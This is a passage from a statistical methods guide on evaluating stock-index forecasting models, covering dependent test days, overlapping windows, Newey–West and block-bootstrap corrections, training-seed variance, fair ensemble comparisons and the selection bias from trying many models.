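Stock indices drift upward, so they do not quite meet the 50% condition. With the round figures used earlier, always forecasting a rise is right on 54% of calm days and 51% of rough ones. Calm days cluster, so correct forecasts do too. But if the market spends half its time in each state and switches every 100 days on average, the standard error is only about 4% larger than for independent days. Christoffersen and Diebold warn that the autocorrelation of signs (their correlation with earlier signs) is unlikely to reveal this kind of dependence. That warning hardly matters for a standard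 error, because dependence affects the variance of a total only through such correlations.

A researcher can check for dependence between days by calculating the correlation between each day's score and the previous day's. With 500 independent days, this correlation has a standard error of about 1/√500 = 0.045, so a value within 0.09 of zero is no cause for concern. When comparing two models, the researcher should calculate it for the loss differential instead of either model's scores.

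The autocorrelation of returns is a poor substitute for the autocorrelation of their signs. Portnaya found that returns can be clearly correlated when their signs barely are. The reverse can also happen, because large moves in the other direction can hide a consistent pattern of signs.

### Overlapping forecasts

A researcher who scores a five-day forecast every day gets 500 results from about 500 days, but neighboring results share four of their five days. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows that the correlation between two averages of independent returns exactly equals the share of days their windows have in common. Averages of 36 returns, taken one step apart, therefore have a correlation of 35/36, or about 0.97, even though past returns can't predict the next one.

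Directional scores depend only on the signs of returns, which are less strongly correlated than the returns themselves. If returns follow a bell curve centered at zero and two of them have a correlation of *r*, their signs have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin(*r*). For a model that always makes the same forecast, this is also the correlation between its scores.

| Days between two five-day forecasts | Correlation of returns | Correlation of scores |
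|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

The variance of an average includes the covariance of every pair of days. In a long test, this multiplies the variance by one plus twice the sum of the correlations, so

effective sample size = *n*/(1 + 2 × sum of correlations).

Here the divisor is 1 + 2 × 1.39 = 3.8, so the 500 days count as about 130 independent days. The standard error of the accuracy is 4.3 percentage points instead of 2.2. An ordinary test at the 0.05 level, which ignores the overlap, would give a false positive 31% of the time.

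Dependence between days has less effect when forecasts change often. For forecasts without skill that are evenly split between "up" and "down", the correlation between two days' scores is the correlation between the outcomes' signs multiplied by the correlation between the forecasts. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and this halves with each further day, the variance is only 1.9 times what it would be if the days were independent, and 500 days count as about 270. When comparing two models, the increase in variance depends on how long each disagreement lasts.

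The simplest remedy is to score only every fifth day, which leaves 100 independent results. This loses relatively little information, because the 500 overlapping scores of the unchanging forecast were equivalent to only 130 independent ones. Cheung used non-overlapping windows at every horizon and suggests that overlapping windows could recover some statistical power at long horizons. By the same calculation, overlapping 128-day windows would increase the effective sample size by only a little over a third.

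Forecasts with overlapping horizons can have nearly uncorrelated errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested 61 weather forecasts, started six days apart and each running 35 days ahead. The errors of neighboring forecasts had a correlation of only 0.08. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the effective sample size is *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), or about 52. Those forecasts were for the 35th day alone, whereas a five-day return adds up all five days.

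### Several markets on the same dates

Pooling markets causes dependence within each day. If *k* markets receive the same forecasts and each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of markets = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For six stock indices whose returns have a correlation of 0.7, the sign formula gives ρ = 0.49, and the effective number of markets is 6/3.47 = 1.7. Adding markets helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about two. The 12,600 forecasts from ten such indices over five years carry about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. The reduction is smaller when a model makes different forecasts for different markets.

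Cheung's longest horizon has both problems. Each test period lasted about two years, long enough for only three separate 128-day windows, so a few hundred results on S&P 500 stocks came from about three sets of dates. If the 107 stocks' returns had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a forecaster who always predicted a rise would get the equivalent of about five independent results per set, or 15 in all.

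Researchers can avoid estimating these correlations by treating each date as one observation. If the ensemble is right on four of six markets on a given day and the LSTM on three, that day's difference is 1/6. They then calculate the standard error from the 500 daily differences. A bootstrap also avoids estimating the correlations if it resamples whole dates, keeping each date's markets together. Markets in different time zones can react to the same news on successive dates, so resampling several consecutive dates at a time is safer.

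### Long-run variance

With real data, a researcher has to estimate the correlations between days. Let γₖ be the covariance between daily values *k* days apart, called the autocovariance at lag *k*, so that γ₀ is the ordinary variance. The long-run variance is γ₀ plus twice the sum of the autocovariances at all positive lags. Dividing it by *n* gives the variance of the average, and the Diebold–Mariano test uses the square root of that as its standard error.

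Adding up every estimated autocovariance does not work, because each estimate is noisy. The Newey–West method, published in 1987, uses only nearby days and gives less weight to longer lags:

long-run variance = γ₀ + 2 × the sum of (1 − *k*/*M*)γₖ for *k* from 1 to *M* − 1.

*M* is called the bandwidth, and software often takes the number of lags, *M* − 1, as input. The falling weights keep the estimate from being negative, but they make it too small when the correlations are positive. The table shows the average size of this error for five-day forecasts, using the correlations above.

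| Bandwidth | Variance relative to independent days (true value 3.8) | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.0 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 50 | 3.7 | 5% |

A bandwidth equal to the forecast horizon is too short, but a long one makes the variance estimate noisier. With 500 days, the estimate's typical error is about 12% at a bandwidth of 5 and 37% at 50. This noise causes additional false positives, which the table doesn't include. In short samples, both problems are worse, so Newey–West tests tend to reject too often.

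Higher significance thresholds can allow for noise in the variance estimate. One method estimates the long-run variance from the *m* slowest cycles in the data and compares the test statistic with Student's *t* distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. With *m* = 3, the statistic has to exceed 2.45 instead of 1.96.

Newey–West corrections are common in finance. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) applies them to average trading returns and to returns in excess of a passive investment. A paper that uses them should report the bandwidth, since the result can depend on it.

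### The block bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap draws single days at random, which destroys any dependence between them. The block bootstrap, which Cheung credits to a 1989 paper by Künsch, draws runs of consecutive days instead. The procedure for the running example, with blocks of ten days, is as follows.

1. List the daily differences in date order: +1 if only the ensemble was right, −1 if only the LSTM was right, and 0 otherwise.
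2. Form every run of ten consecutive days. There are 491 of these in 500 days, and they overlap.
3. Draw 50 runs at random, allowing repeats, and join them into a new 500-day series.
4. Calculate the ensemble's gain in the new series.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains is the confidence interval.

Subtracting the observed gain of one point from all 10,000 results centers them on zero. The p-value is the share of these shifted results that are at least one point from zero in either direction.

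Blocks preserve the dependence between days within each block but break it where two blocks join. On average, the resulting variance is almost the same as the Newey–West estimate with a bandwidth equal to the block length, so the table above applies here too. For five-day forecasts, five-day blocks are too short and 20-day blocks are reasonable. Fifty-day blocks reduce the bias further, but the 500 days contain only ten non-overlapping blocks of that length, so the interval depends heavily on a few stretches of the market.

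Theory suggests that the best block length grows roughly with the cube root of the number of days. For 500 days, the cube root is about eight, so eight-day blocks are a sensible starting point for one-day forecasts. For longer horizons, blocks should be several times the length of the horizon. A researcher can choose one length in advance for the main result and also report results for a shorter and a longer one, because the evidence is weak if the conclusion changes with block length.

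### When dependence is strong

All of these corrections can fail when dependence is strong. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated two forecasts with the same average squared error. One ignored a slowly changing predictor, so its errors tended to persist. They varied how strongly the predictor correlated with its own previous value and ran each test 10,000 times at the 0.05 level, with thresholds that allow for noise in the variance estimate. They then repeated the simulations with a real difference in accuracy between the forecasts. The table gives results for 100 observations.

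| Correlation of the predictor | False positives, bandwidth 4 | Real difference detected, bandwidth 4 | False positives, bandwidth 100 | Real difference detected, bandwidth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.99 | 76.0% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

The test works well up to a correlation of 0.5. At 0.9, it rejects the null hypothesis less often when the forecasts differ than when they are equally good, so a significant result is no evidence that they differ. A longer bandwidth reduces false positives but makes real differences harder to detect.

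Coroneo and Iacone point out that it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a nearly equal rival, because a naive benchmark often makes similar errors for many periods in a row. They compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the constant forecast's average squared error was more than ten times the model's, but the loss differential had a correlation of 0.86 from one quarter to the next. Two of the test versions least prone to false positives did not find the difference significant at the 0.05 level.

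One-day directional scores rarely have this problem, because successive signs are almost independent. Price forecasts are more vulnerable. Chen's tree-based models probably underpredicted prices repeatedly as the market reached new highs, and such errors can make the loss differential persistent. Coroneo and Iacone repeat Diebold's advice to check for persistence before testing. They note that the block bootstrap, too, is reliable only when dependence is not too strong for the length of the sample.

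### Noise from estimated parameters

Errors can also persist because a model's parameters are estimated from limited training data. A coefficient that is slightly too high affects forecasts throughout the test period, and adding test days does not average out the error. The usual standard error therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty about which kind of model would be better with ideal parameters, as opposed to which forecasts were better.

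Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, propose a test that needs no information about how the forecasters trained their models. It calculates the average loss differential over a short moving window, divides each average by its standard error, and takes the largest absolute value. Their rule of thumb gives a window of 17 days for a 500-day test. A parameter error has little effect on any one window if it is small compared with the noise in 17 days.

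The largest value needs a higher threshold than 1.96. A 500-day test contains about 29 separate 17-day windows. If these were independent, at least one would give a value above 1.96 by chance 77% of the time. Demetrescu and colleagues therefore derive the threshold from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values.

They ran 2,500 simulations of each setting with equally good predictors, using squared error and a significance level of 0.05. With ordinary regression, the Diebold–Mariano test worked well, giving false positives 4% to 7% of the time. The table shows the results for LASSO and ridge regression, two common machine-learning methods that shrink coefficients toward zero.

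| Initial training observations | Test observations | False positives, Diebold–Mariano | False positives, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 300 | 27.6% | 15.9% |
| 500 | 50 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 300 | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The new test is more reliable in every row, but it still gives too many false positives when the training period is much shorter than the test period. Most index studies instead have several times as many training days as test days.

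The new test can also find temporary advantages. In one set of simulations, one predictor was better in the first tenth of 400 test observations, the other was better in the last tenth, and they were equally good in between. With 300 initial training observations, the new test detected a difference 34% of the time. The Diebold–Mariano test did so only 3% of the time, because the two advantages canceled out in the overall average. If one predictor is better throughout, the Diebold–Mariano test has more power.

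The new test is a poor choice for detecting a small, steady gain in directional accuracy. Its theory covers squared and absolute errors but not right-or-wrong scores, where a tiny change in a forecast can turn a success into a failure. Estimates from short windows are also very noisy. With 15% discordant days, the gain over 17 days has a standard error of 9.4 percentage points, which is too large to detect a constant one-point advantage.

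Demetrescu and colleagues applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasts. For housing starts, the professionals' advantage over simple statistical forecasts came largely from the recessions around 1980 and the COVID-19 pandemic. At other times, the two performed about equally well, so an average over the whole period would be a poor guide to the professionals' advantage in a normal year.

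### When the market itself changes

None of these corrections covers a change in the market, because they all estimate uncertainty from the test days alone.

*Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (Taylor, 2026) tested a popular trading signal on NASDAQ-100 futures. The bearish version occurs when the price rises above its overnight range during London trading hours and then falls back inside. It predicts that the price at 4 p.m. in New York will be below the midpoint of the overnight range. This target differs from the index's daily change, so the signal's accuracy can't be compared with that of ordinary daily forecasts.

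The signal was right 59.0% of the time in 2022, when the market fell, but only 30% to 37% of the time in each year from 2023 to 2025, when the market mostly rose. We can use Taylor's totals to calculate the result for all days after 2022. The intervals are Wilson intervals.

| Period | Signal days | Days right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61 | 36 | 59.0% | 46.5% to 70.5% |
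| 2023 to mid-2026 | 197 | 67 | 34.0% | 27.8% to 40.9% |
| Whole period | 258 | 103 | 39.9% | 34.1% to 46.0% |

The later accuracy is far below the interval for 2022, and an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The interval for 2022 correctly measured how much chance could affect a result in that year's market, but it gave no information about the next year's market. The whole-period accuracy of 39.9% is also misleading, because it is well below the accuracy in 2022 and above the accuracy in each of the next three years.

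Taylor attributes the change to the trend. The bearish signal was right on 70.8% of days in a downtrend and 24.8% in an uptrend, and Taylor concludes that it contained no information beyond the trend. Taylor defines the trend by comparing the closing price with a 20-day average, but does not say whether that price is the previous day's close or the same day's. If it is the same day's, the definition already includes part of the outcome, which would exaggerate the gap between the two percentages.

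Changes like this limit what a short test can establish, however many forecasts it contains. Suppose the ensemble's true advantage over the LSTM varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two points. A two-year test's estimate of the long-run gain then has an extra standard error of 2/√2 = 1.4 points. Combining this with the standard error of 1.73 points from the choice of days widens the interval from (−2.4, +4.4) to (−3.4, +5.4) points. More markets or intraday forecasts would not reduce the extra uncertainty if the same market conditions affected all of them. Two years of data are also too few to measure it reliably.

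The practical response is to report results for separate periods, each with its own interval. Suppose the 75 discordant days in the running example were split as follows.

| Period | Only the ensemble right | Only the LSTM right | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 days | 24 | 15 | +3.6 points | −1.3 to +8.5 |
| Last 250 days | 16 | 20 | −1.6 points | −6.3 to +3.1 |
| All 500 days | 40 | 35 | +1.0 point | −2.4 to +4.4 |

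The intervals are too wide to conclude that the ensemble has lost its advantage, although it seems to have. The gains in the two periods differ by 5.2 points (standard error 3.5, p = 0.13). The difference needs its own test even when the gain is significant in one period and not in the other, because the two gains could still be almost the same size.

Researchers should choose the periods before seeing the results, for example by using calendar years. Someone who searches for the dividing date with the largest change in accuracy will usually find an impressive one by chance. Charts of accuracy over the latest 250 days can also mislead. Neighboring points share 249 days, so a model with constant skill will still seem to go through long good and bad spells.

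A finding is more convincing if it holds across different periods. Cheung compared a single model trained on all sectors with separate models for each sector, over three successive two-year test periods and at three forecast horizons. The sector models had larger errors in all nine comparisons, significantly so in seven. The nine comparisons are not independent, but the result did not depend on one unusual period.

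## Separating training luck from a better method

The tests so far compare two trained models and allow for luck in the choice of test days, but not for luck in training. If the researcher in the running example retrained the LSTM with a new random seed, it might be right on 258 or 272 of the same 500 days instead of 265, and the ensemble's five-day lead could more than double or disappear.

### Why two runs of the same network differ

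Two runs with different seeds start from different weights and use the training data in a different order. Early adjustments to the weights affect later ones, so the runs end with different weights even if they fit the training data equally well. These differences matter a lot when forecasting daily direction, because most forecast returns are close to zero and a tiny change can turn a forecast rise into a forecast fall.

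*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much training luck changes the final error of small language models, with five runs per setting. Varying both the starting weights and the data order gave a standard deviation of 0.0082. Varying only the weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order gave 0.0072. If the variances from the two sources added, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

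Training a network twice with the same seed can give different results, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained networks to choose portfolios of Taiwanese stocks. Five runs with the same seed differed by up to 390 percentage points in total return over an 18-month test, in which buying and holding the stocks earned 240%.

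Cheung used seed 42 throughout and confirmed that a second run gave identical accuracies. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the numbers, but how much they would change with another seed is unknown. Cheung leaves that question to future work.

### Two claims and two sources of error

A researcher may claim that a particular trained ensemble is better than a particular trained LSTM. This claim is about two fixed sets of weights, and it is enough for someone who plans to use them. Papers usually make the broader claim that one method is better than another on average over training runs. Anyone who will retrain the model needs the broader claim to be true.

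Suppose the researcher trains each model *k* times, scores every run on the same *n* independent days and averages the gains. The variance of that average has two parts:

variance of the gain = *D*/*n* + *S*/*k*.

*D* is the day-to-day variance of the gain after averaging over all possible training runs. *S* is the run-to-run variance of the gain on a fixed set of test days. Using more seeds shrinks only the *S* term, because the *D* term does not depend on the number of seeds, *k*.

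In the running example, the paired standard error with one run of each model was 1.73 points. Suppose one third of its square comes from the days and two thirds from the seeds.

| Runs of each model | Standard error from days | Standard error from seeds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 points | 1.41 points | 1.73 points |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.03 |

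Even with 30 runs of each model, a one-point gain is only about one standard error from zero, and adding more runs would never make it significant. But extra runs can greatly shorten the test period needed. If all runs of a method have the same long-run accuracy, detecting a one-point gain takes about 4,700 trading days (19 years) with ten runs of each model, compared with 11,800 (47 years) with one.

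If every seed produces an equally good network, training luck affects only which days a run happens to get right, and the ordinary paired standard error already includes it. If some seeds produce networks that really are better, the paired standard error is too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated such a case in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, giving the runs' true AUC a standard deviation of 0.01. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test items but not the runs. These intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time, whether there were two runs per method or 12.

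Resampling both levels worked much better. The intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. For an index forecast, each round of this bootstrap draws a set of days, in blocks if necessary, and uses the same days for every run. It also draws runs at random from each method, allowing repeats, then calculates the average gain.

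### How large seed variance is

The effect of the random seed on accuracy varies widely between tasks. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 versions of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.2 points on one task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

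A high score from a lucky seed may not carry over to new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained many image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and compared their scores on two separate groups of test images. Runs in the top quarter on the first group beat the average run on the second by only 0.02 points on average, so their high scores came mostly from luck with particular images.

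Saidd concluded that random seeds hardly matter in financial forecasting. Of the study's 918 runs, 270 were for tuning. The 648 final runs covered every combination of nine network designs, 12 assets, two forecast horizons and three seeds. Saidd divided the variation in root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) into shares for the design, the seed and everything else.

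| Source of variation | Raw errors | Standardized within each asset and horizon | Standardized, without the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 99.90% | 48.32% | 68.33% |
| Seed | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Remainder | 0.09% | 51.64% | 31.66% |

The raw figure for design is so high mainly because the LSTM failed to train properly, and its average errors were 7 to 33 times those of the best design. The seed's share is tiny in every column, which Saidd takes as evidence that three seeds are enough.

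However, the seed's share appears to measure only whether one of the three seeds did better than the others on average, across all designs and assets. Seed 123 will help some networks and hurt others, and these effects will cancel out in the average. Even if all the differences between the 648 results were training luck, the seed's expected share would be only 2/647, or 0.3%, and nearly all of the luck would be in the remainder.

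Saidd's figures for single assets are more informative because their remainder contains only differences between runs. For forecasts four hours ahead, the seed and the remainder together make up 0.25% of the variation for Bitcoin, 0.92% for the Dow Jones index and 2.56% for the euro–dollar exchange rate. Combining the euro–dollar figure with Saidd's average errors for each design gives a typical standard deviation between runs of about 0.0001, roughly ten times the gap between the two best designs, whose errors were 0.00152 and 0.00153. The weaker designs may account for most of this variation, but seeds could still easily decide the order of two close competitors, even though they hardly affect the gap between a good design and a bad one. These shares apply to the size of errors and may differ for directional accuracy.

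### The paired-seed protocol

In November 2025, Du proposed a protocol for judging gains of one or two points from a few training runs:

1. Train the old and new models with the same seed and score both on the same test set.
2. Record the new model's accuracy minus the old one's.
3. Repeat for each of the other seeds.
4. Calculate a 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference by resampling the differences. Du uses a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skewness.
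5. Run a sign-flip test, which is a permutation test that randomly reverses the signs of the differences.
6. Claim a significant improvement only if the interval is entirely above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

Du tried the protocol with three seeds on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), CIFAR-10N (the same photographs with human labeling errors in the training data) and AG News (news headlines in four categories). Some modified models used only label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Others also used stronger distortion of the photographs or random removal of words from the headlines. The last column gives p-values from Welch's t-test, a standard test that ignores the pairing.

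| Data and change | Average gain | BCa interval | Sign-flip p-value | Welch p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 1.82 points | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, both changes | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, both changes | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
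| AG News, both changes | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

Du presents the protocol's failure to find any significant improvement as useful caution about small gains, but with three seeds it could not have found one. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of signs. Even if all three are positive, reversing all of them gives an average equally far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/8 = 0.25. (The values of 0.24 come from sampling the combinations at random instead of listing all eight.) A gain of 30 points on every seed would still not have been significant. Du acknowledges that the small number of differences causes this and defends it as a guardrail, but the lack of significant results is not evidence against an improvement.

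With *k* seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2¹⁻ᵏ, the same limit as for a net gain of *k* days. Du writes that the protocol can detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but with exactly five the minimum is 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds, and with six, all the differences must have the same sign. With seven, one small difference can have the opposite sign.

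The bootstrap interval has the opposite problem, because it excludes zero too often. An ordinary bootstrap of three differences draws the smallest one three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7% of the time. The 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the smallest difference to the largest and excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. If neither method is better, that happens a quarter of the time. The BCa correction moves the cutoffs, but the interval still cannot extend beyond the observed differences.

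Du also ran a control in which the old and new models were identical. The gain was exactly zero on every seed, because two identical models trained with the same seed are the same network. This confirms that the code is repeatable, but it can't show how often training luck would produce a false positive under this protocol. A better control would give the two copies different seeds.

Sharing seeds may not reduce the noise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that it helps only if the two models' scores are positively correlated across seeds. Knopov and Shvai compared the item scores of two methods for training image models and found almost the same correlation whether the seeds matched (0.878) or not (0.876). An LSTM and a different kind of network have different sets of weights, so the same seed does not give them a common starting point. Pairing by test day remains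 essential because both models are forecasting the same market.

If the runs are independent, a researcher can use an exact test that shuffles which runs belong to which method. With four runs of each method, there are 70 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and three or four scores are too few to check that. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Knopov and Shvai analyzed, a minority of seeds did much worse than the rest, with the worst about eight points below the median.

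The number of seeds needed for 80% power follows the same formula as the number of days, *k* = 7.85 × *S*/δ². *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this formula in comparing networks with and without memory in a simulated grid world. With the seed part assumed in the running example, detecting a one-point gain requires 16 seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the variance from a pilot of about ten seeds. Smaller pilots can lead to too few runs, as did two thirds of the five-run pilots that Knopov and Shvai used to plan tests of whether two methods were equally good.

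Those 16 seeds would show only that the method is better on the 500 test days. With enough seeds, almost any difference on those days becomes significant, including one that would disappear on other days. For example, Lin and colleagues used 100 networks to rank 103 stocks each day, and the average correlation between a day's ranking and the stocks' returns was 0.0043. Treating the networks as independent observations gives a p-value of 0.00018. Lin and colleagues reject that p-value because all the networks were tested on the same 345 days, and chance in those days alone gives the average correlation a standard error of about 0.0054, which is larger than the correlation itself.

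### Thirty runs of each network on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz provide the most thorough recent evidence on training luck in index forecasting. They predicted the S&P 500's next-day close from nine inputs, including the latest close, expected volatility, interest rates and unemployment. They tested 12 versions of the LSTM and 12 of the simpler recurrent neural network (RNN), which also processes a sequence step by step but lacks the LSTM's mechanism for controlling what it retains. After choosing settings on validation data, they trained each version 30 times, making 720 networks in all.

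The baseline is the persistence forecast, which for price levels means that tomorrow's close will equal today's. Its root mean squared error over the 966 test days was 53.16 index points.

| Family (six versions each) | Average error of each version | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 to 56.81 | 0.51 to 1.40 |
| LSTM, several layers | 54.41 to 57.41 | 0.50 to 1.14 |
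| RNN, one layer | 56.16 to 58.79 | 0.70 to 7.06 |
| RNN, several layers | 53.97 to 56.12 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

All 24 network averages are worse than persistence. The best network, a three-layer RNN, had an average error of 53.97. Five linear regression models also did worse than persistence, with errors between 54.63 and 55.19.

Persistence is hard to beat because tomorrow's price is usually very close to today's. A model that explained 1% of the variation in daily changes would predict the direction correctly about 53% of the time, but it would reduce the error only from 53.16 to about 52.89. That 0.27-point improvement is smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of even the most stable network.

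One run did beat persistence, with an error of 52.99. It was the best of 180 runs of the single-layer RNN, the family with the worst averages. A paper that reported only this run could have presented that family as an improvement on persistence.

Sitaula and Opitz then averaged the forecasts of ten runs of the best single-layer LSTM, and did the same for the three-layer RNN. The LSTM ensemble's error was 53.90 and the RNN ensemble's was 53.71. Neither was significantly worse than persistence (Diebold–Mariano p-values of 0.178 and 0.250).

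The two sources of error can differ greatly in size, as the three-layer RNN shows. Its 30 runs had a standard deviation of 0.31 points, so their average has a standard error of only 0.06 points from seeds. The network is 0.81 points worse than persistence, about 14 standard errors, so more runs would almost certainly not change the result on these days. But the Diebold–Mariano result for the RNN ensemble implies a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of days. The ensemble's deficit of 0.55 points is therefore well within what chance could produce, and only a longer test could show whether persistence is really better.

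Many published studies report much larger gains over simple forecasts, and Sitaula and Opitz blame three practices:

- **Denoised targets.** Some researchers smooth the price series and then measure how well their model forecasts the smoothed prices. Smoothing removes many of the sudden moves that make real prices hard to forecast. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the reported error by 10 to 20 points without improving forecasts of actual prices.
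- **Missing baselines.** An error of 54 points may look good beside another network's 57. Without the persistence forecast's 53.16, readers cannot tell that both networks did worse than a rule that needs no training.
- **Best-of-N reporting.** Some researchers train a network 10 to 30 times and publish only the best run, which Sitaula and Opitz estimate lowers the error by one to three points. The estimate is plausible, because the best of 30 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations better than the mean.

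They estimate that these practices together could turn a true error of about 55 points into a reported 34, which would look like an improvement of more than a third over persistence. The 34 is not a measured result, because they calculated all their own results on actual prices.

Reporting only the best of several training runs can also create a one-point gain in directional accuracy. If a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across random seeds, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that seeds had only a modest effect on typical results, but that it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than average. A researcher who reports the best run of a new method and a single run of the old one can therefore find a gain even when the methods are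 equally good.

### Comparing an ensemble fairly

Averaging the forecasts of several runs cancels part of their training luck, so an ensemble has an advantage over a single run even if both use the same method. For squared error, the advantage is exact:

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from the ensemble's forecast.

The last term cannot be negative, so an ensemble's squared error can never be higher than the average squared error of its members. In Sitaula and Opitz's benchmark, averaging reduced the LSTM's error by 0.16 points and the RNN's by 0.26. By this formula, the ten networks' forecasts were typically only four or five index points from the ensemble's, which left little to gain from averaging them.

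To measure the benefit of a new method, researchers should compare an ensemble of it with an equally large ensemble of the old method. To measure the benefit of averaging, they should compare the ensemble with its own average member. Comparing it with one run of the old method mixes the two benefits and adds the luck of that run. In the benchmark, the RNN ensemble's error was 0.19 points lower than the LSTM ensemble's. The difference would have been 0.35 points against the average single LSTM, and 0.91 points against an LSTM one standard deviation worse than average, nearly five times the difference between the two ensembles.

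For directional accuracy, averaging can help or hurt. If three models are each right 53% of the time and their successes are independent, a majority vote is right 54.5% of the time. The ensemble's one-point lead in the running example could therefore come entirely from combining models. Real models forecasting the same index make many of the same mistakes, so combining them usually helps less. Because the vote is wrong whenever most members are wrong, an ensemble can even be less accurate than its average member.

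If the ensemble in the running example combines ten networks, the researcher should train the LSTM ten times, combine those runs in the same way and compare the two ensembles on the same 500 days. If the LSTM ensemble also scores 54%, the comparison gives no evidence that the new method improves accuracy. Each ensemble's score still depends partly on training luck, though less than a single network's does. To measure how much the scores vary, the researcher needs several ensembles with no networks in common, because sharing networks makes the ensembles' scores more alike.

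The same comparison works for an ensemble that mixes several kinds of model. The researcher picks the best kind on the validation data and trains as many copies of it as the mixed ensemble has members. The copies need to differ only slightly for the comparison to be fair. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced most of the benefit of an ensemble.

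## Correcting for the number of models tried

Picking the best of several models produces an apparent gain by luck, just as picking the best of several training runs does. The tests in earlier sections assume that the researcher chose both models before seeing how either did on the test days. If the researcher tried many models and tested only the winner, the p-value will be too small and the estimated gain too large.

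### How luck grows with the number of models

When there is no real difference to find, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Studies often compare this many models. Weinberg tested 35, and Sitaula and Opitz tested 24 versions of two networks.

The best score rises with the number of models tried, even if none of them has skill. Over 500 days, the accuracy of a model without skill averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 such models scores about 54.2% on average. This is slightly higher than the ensemble's 54.0% in the running example.

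| Models tried | Chance of at least one false positive, independent models | Average best score, independent models | Average best score, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 14% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

The last column accounts for models trained on the same data making many of the same mistakes. Each model's score includes some luck shared by all the models and some specific to that model. Picking the best model selects only for the specific luck, which has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole score, where ρ is the correlation between models. When ρ is 0.7, as it is between the LSTM and the ensemble, this factor is 0.55, and the chance of at least one false positive in 20 one-sided tests falls from 64% for independent models to about 24%.

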